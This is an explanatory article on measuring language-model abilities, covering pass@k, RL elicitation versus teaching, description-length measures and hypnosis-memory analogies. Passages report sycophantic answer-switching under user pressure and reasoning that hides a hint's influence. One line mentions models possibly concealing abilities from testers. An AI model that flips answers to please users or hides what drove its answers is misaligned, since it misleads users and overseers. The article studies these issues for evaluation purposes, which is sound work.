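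Testers don't know p, so they sample n answers and count the correct ones, c. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p tends to give too low a result. Suppose one of four answers is right and k is 2. The formula then gives 1 − 0.75², or 0.44. But there are six ways to pick two of the four answers, and three of them include the right one, so a better estimate is 0.5. The unbiased formula does this counting for any n, c and k:

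pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices with no correct answer. The tester then averages the result over all the problems. *QuestA* (2025) uses at least 2k samples, which keeps the estimate from varying too much.

A model can also get a problem right by guessing if it has enough tries. On the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 23% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems where guessing is even easier, because there are only 30 different answers. Before further training, the model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 tries, but this is weak evidence that it understood probability.

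Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right on at least a fraction τ of its tries. Suppose model A is right half the time on every problem, while model B is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both score 50% on a single try. Pass@256 is practically 100% for A and 50% for B, but Cover@0.8 is 0% for A and 50% for B. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and that the weight shifts towards τ = 0 as k grows. At very large k, pass@k therefore measures little more than the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. For similar reasons, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32.

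### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. With one try, the trained models were clearly better. As the number of tries rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had even left the models unable to solve some problems they could solve before.

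To check whether the base model had only guessed its right answers, they read the reasoning behind those answers on the GSM8K problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The same was true of five out of six problems on the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result, although six AIME problems is a small sample.

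Training on mathematics can reduce the number of problems a model is able to solve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain this as polarization. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of its tries, and training makes it solve one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average score on a single try rises from 10% to 45%, but its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 tries, falls from almost 100% to 50%. Most users would still prefer the trained model, since they ask once and can't always tell which of 256 answers is right.

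Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, collected 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing its most probable token, got wrong before further training and right afterwards. When they sampled answers from the earlier model instead, it solved each of the 29 within 64 tries, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time.

The broadest comparison is by Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, and covers 20 released models. All of them had already learned to reason at length before the reinforcement learning, so the study tests what the rewards added to that. Yang divided each change in score into three parts:

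- finishing, or giving an answer before the token limit;
- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight of its attempts, minus the reverse.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. A trained model scored 68% on the problems where it had gained by finishing within 4,000 tokens, while its predecessor scored 44%. The predecessor scored 80% on those problems when Yang gave it 64,000 tokens. Where the earlier models already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

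Eight attempts are too few to show that a problem is out of reach, because a model with a 10% chance of solving it on each try will fail all eight about 43% of the time. Some of the problems counted as newly solved were therefore probably within reach before training, which makes the small figure for reach more convincing. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these held up after more sampling or a close reading of the solutions.

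### Small improvements that multiply

Wang and colleagues disagree with the conclusion that training creates nothing new. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the model will solve the whole problem 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time. A moderate improvement in each step therefore makes a full solution about 70 times as likely. Success rates multiply in the same way in the Tower of Hanoi, where small errors in each step meant that models almost never finished.

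One study used invented systems of algebra, so that the models could not have memorized the answers. It trained models only on problems with a single operation and tested them on problems with two to five. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This also shows how reinforcement learning can get around the zero-advantage problem, because a model that never solves the long problem in training can still be rewarded for solving short ones.

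Whether this is a new capability depends on what success rate counts as being able to solve a problem. Wang and colleagues count a problem as unsolvable for a model if its chance per try is below about 2.3%. They chose this figure because 128 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 3/128. A model with a 0.24% chance per try falls below that threshold, but it would still succeed at least once in 128 tries about 27% of the time, and in 2,000 tries about 99% of the time. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could already solve the problem if k, the number of tries, was large enough, although its success rate was too low to be useful.

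The calculation also assumes that a model can combine the steps, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model trained on chains of three to five small algebra problems, where each problem after the first needs the previous result. Reinforcement learning helped a lot when the model had already seen worked solutions to chains of two. Without those, it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with 2025 work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which models did learn from rewards to combine skills they already had separately. *OMEGA* (2025) is closer to the negative result, since models trained on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that required both.

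Training on combined problems works better than ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with four billion parameters trained on pairs of linked problems scored 69% on a test of problems linked in threes, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that such training also improves the individual skills, while training on the skills alone may not be enough to solve the combinations. These average scores don't show whether the base model would have solved a few of the triple problems in a thousand tries.

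Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked at the form of the solutions as well as their number. In their task, Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. From 3, 7, 8 and 2 it could make 60 as (3 + 7) × (8 − 2), which has two separate halves, or 45 as 3 + (7 × (8 − 2)), which nests one operation inside another. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and produced arrangements they had not met in training. They learned the balanced arrangements before the deeply nested ones, and some nested ones stayed difficult. The models seem to have done more than repeat old solutions more often, though they built the new ones from familiar pieces.

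### Longer training and a little teaching

The length of the training may also matter. In the study by Du and colleagues, a short period of reinforcement learning mainly taught a small model to format its answers properly. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. Du and colleagues then took the model as it was before reinforcement learning and artificially strengthened the internal features that the training had amplified, most of which related to layout. This raised the share of correct answers in the required format to 19.2% without changing the model's weights.

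They then continued the training for 2,000 more steps. The share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting cannot explain. Yang, like Cai and colleagues, cites earlier work known as ProRL, which reported that prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve. But Yang's 20 models included a later ProRL model, and on physics problems its gain at its own token limit came almost entirely from finishing answers within that limit.

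Cai and colleagues used a curriculum to try to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems the model could barely solve and those it just failed to solve. They picked ten of each, trained the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to those twenty, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

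This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves in 256 tries, but it doesn't show that rewards alone can do so. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions adds new reasoning patterns. However, there were only about 60 worked solutions, and the teacher's instructions included things like checking one's work and trying several approaches. The solutions may have taught the model new mathematics or only encouraged habits it already had.

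### Borrowing a word, then one token in 25

If further training mostly makes an existing ability easier to reach, a small intervention might do the same for a model without that training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), tried a series of such interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. On 120 AIME problems with 16 tries at each, the base model was right on 10.00% of tries, and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning was right on 19.32%.

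The first method tested, power sampling, makes replies that are already probable for the base model even more probable. If training did only this, power sampling should have closed much of the gap between the base model and the trained model. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, it recovered 18% of the gain from training, but it gave no consistent improvement on the AIME problems.

Then they ran both models side by side and compared their most probable next tokens at every position. Where the tokens matched, the base model sampled as usual. Otherwise, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token. With these substitutions, the base model got 18.44% of its answers right, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

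Every one of these replies began with "Alright", because the trained model nearly always starts with "Alright, I have this problem". Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to start with that word and gave it no further help. It scored 13.23%, achieving 35% of the gain. In another version, they also used the base model's most probable token instead of a random sample wherever the two models disagreed.

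| How the reply was produced | Right on a single try | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Finally, Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the trained model's later choices with simple rules. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per reply, often just before it checks something, while the base model writes it 0.3 times. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" where the trained model tends to lowered its score to 4.48%, and combining a "Wait" rule with an "Alright" rule lowered it to 0.26%, evidently because interrupting a sound calculation does more harm than good. In successful replies to problems the base model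 had failed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words like "Alright" and "Wait" made up only about 2%.

The opening word is the clearest sign of a latent capability in this experiment. It is the same for all 120 problems and contains no mathematics, much like "Let's think step by step" or just "First," which helped an older model in 2022. The base model generated everything after it. The evidence is not very strong, however. The gain is 3.2 points, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs. The longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and Zhang and colleagues tested openings on just this one model.

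The 90.5% is more impressive but harder to interpret. The trained model contributed about 250 of the roughly 6,200 tokens in an average reply, at places that depended on the problem. Those tokens could carry a lot of information. Ten choices between two equally likely tokens are enough to pick one number out of 1,000, and the trained model made hundreds of choices, many among more than two options. If a strong chess player chose one move in 25 for a beginner, the beginner's results would also improve, but we would not conclude that the beginner had been a strong player all along. Because the helpful tokens come from the trained model, the result fits equally well with the view that training taught the model which choices to make and the view that training only brought out what was already there.

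Training directly changes relatively few of the model's choices, and the base model can carry on sensibly from a good choice. With 256 tries, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the mixture of the two 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The trained model's choices may therefore still help the base model, even though the trained model solves a narrower range of problems when given many tries. But the mixture is a third system, and its successes don't prove that either model could have found the same solutions alone.

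### Counting the bits that training adds

Another approach is to measure how much a model has to learn before it can do a task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this in bits for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples that include the answers. If the model assigns probability p to the correct answer, its loss on that example is −log₂(p) bits. When it considers two answers equally likely, p is 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit. At p = 0.93, the loss is about 0.1 bits.

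Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a list of labels. Both have the same model and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. For each label, she needs to send only as many bits as the model's loss on it, because Bob's copy makes the same prediction as hers. A predictable label therefore takes far fewer bits than a surprising one. After each label, both train their copies on it, so Bob ends up with all the labels and the same trained model as Alice.

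Some of what Alice sends helps Bob's model with future questions, and some is detail that no amount of training could have predicted. The excess description length, or EDL, keeps only the useful part:

EDL = sum of the losses on n labels, each measured before training on it − n × final loss on new examples

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions at chance, and both end training with a loss of 0.1 bits per label on new examples. They differ only in how they get there:

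| | Losses on ten labels, in bits | Sum | 10 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1, then 0.1 nine times | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Gradual learner | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

A test would find no difference between these models either before or after training. But the fast learner needed less than one bit of information from the training data, while the gradual learner took in five times as much. One bit seems too little to teach a complicated task, so the fast learner could probably do the task already and only had to learn what the test required. Ten labels are too few to prove much, but the same comparison works with thousands.

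Donoway and colleagues also expect EDL per example to change differently in the two cases as the training set grows. When training elicits something the model already has, most of the improvement comes from the first few examples, so EDL per example falls steadily. When training teaches something new, EDL per example may rise at first. Suppose a task depends on ten separate facts, and each example shows one of them at random. The model will need about 29 examples on average to see all ten, and it can't do well on new questions until it has seen most of them.

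The measure has the advantage of not counting memorization. A model can memorize random labels, but its loss on new examples stays the same, so the expected EDL is zero. Answer formats are a bigger problem, because a model may learn to write "The answer is" before it learns anything about the answers. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer.

The measure depends on the training algorithm, so a badly chosen learning rate can make an existing ability look as if the model had to be taught it. Donoway and colleagues also have not yet extended the measure to reinforcement learning, so it can't settle the argument over Yue and colleagues' results.

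### One example or thirteen numbers

*Bits That Count*, the experimental companion to Donoway and colleagues' theory, reports that in many cases a few bits in a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues explain how this is possible with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which a model could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of reply is wanted, but it can't teach a model to add. Reynolds and McDonell made much the same argument about worked examples in a prompt.

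The companion experiments also tested the theory directly. When the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in ordinary notation, it later needed 10 to 100 times less information for the target task. Its pattern of learning also changed from the one expected when training teaches a new skill to the one expected when training elicits an existing skill. Unlike most testers, the researchers knew which models already had the skill.

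Other researchers have limited the number of weights that training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of a model's billions, recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, which brought a version of Qwen2.5 with about eight billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K.

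Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text, which is too little space to hold a course in arithmetic. If the rest of the model stays fixed, nearly everything needed for the 91% must have been in it before the further training. This argument is weaker for harder tasks, where Morris and colleagues recovered 90% of the improvement by training a thousandth of the usual number of parameters, which may still be many.

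The size of the change depends on the training method as well as on what the model lacked. Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than another method did to reach the same performance. One likely reason is that supervised training also makes the model copy the wording and style of the solutions it sees, which uses part of the update without improving the answers.

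Yang also cites a study in which reinforcement learning on a single problem gave most of the gain from a full data set, and another in which spurious rewards, which don't depend on correct reasoning, gave much of it. Such rewards can't teach correct reasoning, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

### Two kinds of learning or one scale?

Donoway and colleagues treat eliciting an ability and teaching one as different in kind. When they limited how many weights could change, performance began to suffer at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicited abilities and at more than 1 bit for taught ones, a gap large enough to give their distinction some support.

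But most of the evidence also fits a single scale from elicitation to teaching. In the experiments that trained few parameters, performance rose smoothly as the number of trained parameters grew, with no point at which elicitation stopped and teaching began. Teaching a model a related skill made the target task 10 to 100 times easier to learn, so a model can evidently have part of what a task requires. A model can also learn a simple new rule, such as "answer yes to every question about fish", from very few bits if it already has the concept of a fish. Learning a task from few bits therefore shows that the model already had most of what the task requires, but not necessarily the ability itself.

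The five-step problem shows how the same training can be described as both creating an ability and eliciting one. The model could already do each step 30% of the time, and training made it more reliable at those steps. This raised its success rate on the whole problem from one in about 400 to one in six. The same results can support calling the ability latent, if the question is whether the model could already do the steps, or new, if the model has to solve the whole problem within ten tries.

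It seems best to treat "elicited" and "taught" as two ends of a scale and to state where a result falls between them. "The base model solves 60% of these problems within 256 tries, and reinforcement learning doubles its score on one try" is a clear claim that holds whichever word one prefers. Where an ability falls on the scale also matters for safety. Teaching a model a dangerous ability it lacks takes data, money and expertise, but if the ability needs only a few bits of information, anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to bring it out with a handful of examples. This is also why testers use fine-tuning to look for abilities that a model may be concealing.

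## Does suggestion bring out more knowledge or only more answers?

Testers who cannot fine-tune a model can still try to raise its score by changing the prompt. They might insist that the model knows the answer, or hint at the answer. If the score rises, the new prompt may have brought out knowledge that the plain question didn't. The model may also just have answered more questions, or followed the hint.

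Psychologists studied the same problem in people, because hypnosis was thought to restore lost memories. Orne, Soskis and colleagues (1985) surveyed 167 University of Pennsylvania students, and 96% believed hypnosis could do this. American police forces hypnotized witnesses, and in one kidnapping case a witness recalled a critical licence plate number only under hypnosis.

### What people do for an experimenter

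The psychiatrist Martin Orne suspected that much of what hypnotized people do comes from wanting to be good subjects. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes asking acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They typically asked "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" In another trial, the experimenter gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. These trials were informal, with groups of three or four people, but they show how much people will do once they hear the word "experiment".

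According to Orne, subjects also want the experiment to succeed, so they try to work out what it is meant to show and tend to behave in ways that confirm it. Orne called the cues that reveal this the experiment's demand characteristics. They include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment can guess that their scores are supposed to change. Orne thought people respond to such cues mostly without realising it. When a cue is too obvious, they may overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

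One experiment in Orne's laboratory tested the cues without the sensory deprivation. Subjects spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Some signed release forms and had a red panic button, as in sensory deprivation studies, while others were told they were the control group and had no button. The two groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, six of them significantly, though by a lenient standard. Some of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation may therefore come from the forms and the button.

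To separate the effects of hypnosis from those of its cues, Orne used simulators, people who could not be hypnotized. His team asked them to fake hypnosis in front of an experimenter who didn't know which subjects were faking. The simulators fooled even well-trained hypnotists. If simulators do everything that hypnotized subjects do, the cues are enough to explain the behaviour. But hypnotized subjects might still behave that way for a different reason, so Orne called the method an approximation.

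Language model testers can borrow the idea by keeping the cues and removing the input the capability needs. Suppose a model seems to diagnose illnesses from X-rays, but each prompt also describes the patient's symptoms. The testers can rerun the test without the X-rays. If the score stays the same, the text is enough to explain it, although the model might still have used the X-rays when it had them.

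### More right answers and more wrong ones

Hypnosis seemed to improve memory in early experiments. In 1932 John Stalnaker and Edward Riddle asked people to recall poems and prose they had learned at least a year before, and hypnosis raised the number of correct words by about 54%. But *Reconstructing Memory through Hypnosis* (Orne, Whitehouse and colleagues, 1988) points out that the subjects also wrote more incorrect words. One of them, who could not recall the second stanza of Longfellow's "The Village Blacksmith" when awake, produced a neat rhyming stanza under hypnosis, but only its last line resembled Longfellow's.

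In the best-known modern experiment, from 1983, Jane Dywan and Kenneth Bowers showed subjects a set of line drawings and had them try repeatedly to recall the drawings over the following week. People usually remember a little more with each attempt, so the repetition used up most of the improvement that would have come without hypnosis. In the final session, the experimenters hypnotized half of the subjects and gave the other half instructions meant to motivate them. Highly hypnotizable subjects under hypnosis correctly recalled significantly more new drawings than the control subjects did, but they also made three times as many errors. They reported more than twice as much new material, and less than a third of it was correct, according to *Evaluating Hypnotic Memory Enhancement (Hypermnesia and Reminiscence) Using Multitrial Forced Recall* (Dinges, Whitehouse and colleagues, 1992).

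### Criterion shift

People don't report everything that comes to mind. Someone trying to recall a set of drawings may be certain about a kite and fairly sure about an anchor, but have only a vague feeling about a teapot. Their report criterion is how sure they need to be before they write something down. If they lower it (a criterion shift), they will write down more correct items and more incorrect ones, even though their memory hasn't changed.

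Suppose a group recalls 30 drawings correctly and makes 5 errors. After a suggestion that their memories will now come back clearly, they get 38 right and 25 wrong. A second group, with equally good memories, hears no such suggestion, but the experimenter tells them to guess whenever they are unsure. These invented figures show what a pure criterion shift would look like:

| | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
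|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Suggestion | 38 | 25 | 60% |
| Told to guess | 38 | 25 | 60% |

The second group produced the same eight correct answers by guessing, so the suggestion gave access to nothing new. Counting only correct answers would wrongly credit the suggestion with recovering eight memories. The eight may have been lucky guesses, or they may have been faint memories that people could already access but had been keeping to themselves.

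The comparison has to include the errors, because if the second group had given 60 wrong answers to get 38 right, the suggestion would have had an effect that guessing could not produce.

Dywan and Bowers tried to control for differences in subjects' willingness to report an answer by making them fill a fixed number of lines, guessing if necessary. However, they analysed only the items that subjects presented as memories. As Orne and colleagues note, the results could still depend on each subject's criterion for calling an item a memory, because a hypnotized subject could present as a memory what a control subject marked as a guess. The results are consistent with hypnosis shifting this criterion, but they don't prove that it did.

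### Making everyone answer

In a 1985 experiment by Gordon Stager and Richard Lundy, hypnosis raised the number of correct answers about a film without raising the number of errors, which made the result harder to dismiss. But the questions contained many accurate details that could serve as cues, and subjects could leave questions unanswered. If most of the answers they held back were right, simply becoming more willing to answer would add correct answers and few errors.

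Whitehouse, Dinges and colleagues (1988), in *Hypnotic Hypermnesia*, repeated the experiment but required their 78 students to answer all 40 questions about the film, guessing if necessary. The students also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. Everyone first took the test awake, then about half retook it under hypnosis and the rest retook it awake. The hypnotized students gained about 1.7 correct answers on the second test and the others gained about 2.0, so hypnosis added nothing to the benefit of trying again.

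Hypnosis did make the students more confident in their guesses. When students repeated answers they had first called pure guesses, the hypnotized students now rated 18% of them "moderately confident", compared with 5% for the students who stayed awake. The effect was reliable only for wrong guesses. In an ordinary interview, where people can say "I don't know", the students would probably have reported some of these guesses as memories.

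Dinges and colleagues then tested hypnosis twice under conditions more likely to show a benefit. Their subjects had to fill 40 lines with the names of drawings they had seen a week earlier. In the first experiment, five attempts in a row under hypnosis produced no more correct answers than five attempts awake. In the second, which was closer to Dywan and Bowers' design, subjects were hypnotized only after six attempts awake, and they then added nearly twice as many new errors as new correct items. Subjects who were easier to hypnotize made more of the new errors (a correlation of 0.33) but recalled no more new drawings correctly (−0.03).

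These experiments come from a single laboratory, and watching a film about poster-making is very different from witnessing a crime. *Remembering what did not happen* (Leo, Bruno and Proietti, 2025) describes the evidence on hypnosis and memory as contradictory and cites a randomized study of 60 students in which the hypnosis group recalled more correct items. But a criterion shift would also produce more correct items. Lundy and another colleague also failed to reproduce the 1985 result. For pictures and films, at least, the gains seem to disappear when everyone has to answer.

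The category names in the Toronto experiment, by contrast, helped far more than guessing could explain. A category name gives people a place to look in their memory, unlike a suggestion that they will remember clearly.

Suggestion can also supply an answer. In 1979 William Putnam showed people a videotape of a traffic accident and asked them 15 questions, six of which hinted at something false. Hypnotized subjects made more errors on the misleading questions than subjects who were awake, did no better on the others, and were just as confident. Orne and colleagues also describe a murder case in which a hypnotized suspect was asked leading questions about a rake, a detail that only the police, the hypnotist and the killer knew. The suspect later "remembered" a rake, and that memory served as proof of guilt.

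### Models that guess and models that decline

Most benchmarks for language models count only correct answers, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 50 of 100 questions without guessing, and either would guess right on a fifth of the rest. A model that guesses on the rest will score 60%, and one that responds "I don't know" will score 50%.

Real models differ greatly in this respect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini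 4 Argon.

If two models both got 40 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% would mean about 35 wrong answers and 25 admissions of ignorance, while a rate of 4% would mean about 2 wrong answers and 58 admissions. About 53% of the first model's answers would be right, compared with 95% of the second's, so most users would prefer the second. The second model's score might also understate its knowledge, because it could have got some of the 58 unanswered questions right, but the only way to find out is to make it answer them.

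When a prompt such as "You know this, so be confident" raises a model's score, the tester should first check whether the model declined fewer questions. The tester can then require an answer to every question, both with and without the encouragement, as Whitehouse and colleagues did. If the gain disappears, the encouragement only lowered the model's criterion for answering. If it remains, something else changed, though that could still be the format of the answers.

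For yes-or-no questions, where every reply is an answer, the criterion is how readily the model says "yes". Signal detection theory separates this from the ability to tell the cases apart, which it measures as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true cases that get a "yes", F is the share of false cases that get one, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model with H = 80% and F = 20% has a d′ of about 1.7. If it says "yes" more freely but gets no better at telling true cases from false ones, d′ stays the same, so H may rise to 95% while F rises to about 49%. A tester who looked only at the true cases would see a 15-point improvement.

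Something similar happened on the legal task in *Confidently Wrong*. Solved examples led GPT-5.4 to answer "yes" almost every time, so it must have got nearly every "no" case wrong. On a test with only "yes" cases, the same examples would have seemed to bring out excellent knowledge of the law.

### When the prompt contains an opinion

A hint can change which answer a model gives, as well as whether it answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with an added remark that the user thought a particular answer was right. When the suggested answer was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering but almost never mentioned the suggestion.

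Models also change their answers when a user objects. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three commercial models' answers to mathematical and medical questions, arguing for the right answer when the model had been wrong and for a wrong answer when it had been right. The models switched from wrong to right in 43.5% of all challenges and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Both figures depend on how often the first answer was wrong, so they don't show that the models resisted bad arguments better than good ones.

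The effect on a test score is easy to work out under a simple assumption. Suppose a model gets a share a of the questions right without hints, and that with probability h it drops whatever it would have said and adopts the hinted answer. If a share q of the hints are right, then

score with hints = a + h × (q − a)

With a = 60% and h = 30%, the score is 72% if every hint is right and 42% if every hint is wrong. The hints pull the model's score towards their own accuracy. If 60% of the hints are right, the score stays at 60% even though many answers change. An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that a model ignored the hints.

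Suggestions in a prompt can bias a test in either direction without anyone intending it. A tester who knows the answers may write "Isn't this a case of fraud?" when it is one, and the model gets credit for the tester's knowledge. A doctor who tests a model on difficult cases may mention a mistaken first diagnosis, and the model looks worse than it is.

The formula assumes that the model adopts right and wrong hints equally often. To check this, a tester could take the questions that the model got wrong and suggest the right answer for half of them and a new wrong answer for the other half. If the model accepts 50% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones, it can partly tell good answers from bad ones. If it accepts 50% of both, it is only agreeing with the tester. Wrong first letters served the same purpose in the vocabulary experiments as the wrong suggestions do here.

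Testers can detect a hint's influence more reliably by running the same questions with and without it than by asking the model about it or reading its reasoning. Orne asked people after an experiment what they thought it was about. He warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which subjects don't want to spoil their results by admitting that they guessed the purpose, and experimenters don't want to lose the data. Models also often fail to disclose a hint's influence, whatever the reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The rates in these studies come from models that are now old, and newer ones may give way to hints less often.

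### Are language models like hypnotized people?

*Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025) argues that hypnotized people and language models are alike in three ways. Both produce fluent responses automatically, monitor those responses poorly, and let the immediate context override what they know. The paper compares false memories under hypnosis to the false statements that models make up, and a hypnotist's suggestions to prompts that assign a model a role.

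The similarities in behaviour are real. The invented stanza of "The Village Blacksmith" had the poem's rhythm but not its words, much as a model's made-up reference to a scientific article looks like a real one. Putnam's subjects went along with misleading questions, just as the models that Turpin and colleagues tested went along with a user's mistaken opinion. In both people and models, confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy.

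Riva and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They attribute the errors under hypnosis to reduced monitoring by the brain, and say that models lack a reliable equivalent of this monitoring. But hypnosis is temporary, so researchers can compare the same person with and without it. A model has no waking state to compare with, since everything it writes depends on some prompt. Their paper is a review with no experiment of its own, and they call the parallels "functional, not literal". They don't discuss demand characteristics, which offer another explanation for much of what hypnotized people do. They also state that hypnosis can improve recall of some material, but the experiments that required everyone to answer found no such improvement.

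A missing monitor also can't explain why one current model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it doesn't get right and another to only 4%. Riva and colleagues accept that such flaws vary with a model's size and training. Training is a likely reason for the difference, because developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance or for always giving an answer. They can also unintentionally reward agreement if the people who rate the model's replies prefer to be told they are right. Orne's subjects went along with the experimenter because they hoped to help science, but a model trained on such ratings could behave in much the same way without any such motive.

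## Do assigned roles, stakes and imagined settings change what a model can do?

A prompt can also give a model a role or describe the stakes. A company might start every conversation with "You are a helpful assistant", and a tester might write "You are an expert in chemistry" or add that a lot depends on the answer. These sentences contain no facts about chemistry and no hints about any particular question, so if they change a model's score, they must do so by changing how the model uses the abilities it already has or how it writes its answers.

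### Answering in character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain why a role could matter. If a prompt describes a character and stops where the character is about to speak, a base model will probably continue with something such a character would say. A knowledgeable assistant asked for the capital of France says "Paris", but a small child in a story may say something else, and a model that continues the story well will produce the child's answer.

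According to Shanahan and colleagues, a model doesn't pick one character and keep to it. They compare this to a game of Twenty Questions in which the model is supposed to have an object in mind. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times over, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. In the same way, several characters can fit one prompt. With only two of them, a simple version of the idea is

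P(correct) = P(expert) × P(correct | expert) + P(novice) × P(correct | novice)

Suppose that experts would get 95% of some chemistry questions right and novices 40% (these figures are invented). If a plain prompt makes the model answer as an expert 90% of the time and as a novice the rest, it will score about 90%. If "You are a novice" reduces the expert share to 10%, the score falls to about 46%, although the model's weights and the chemistry stored in them haven't changed. "You are an expert" can raise the score to at most 95%. On this account, a low-skill role can lower a score much more than an expert role can raise it.

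A role also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It would name France, the 2018 winners, as the reigning champions. Telling it that it is a football expert living in 2023 would not help, except by encouraging a lucky guess.

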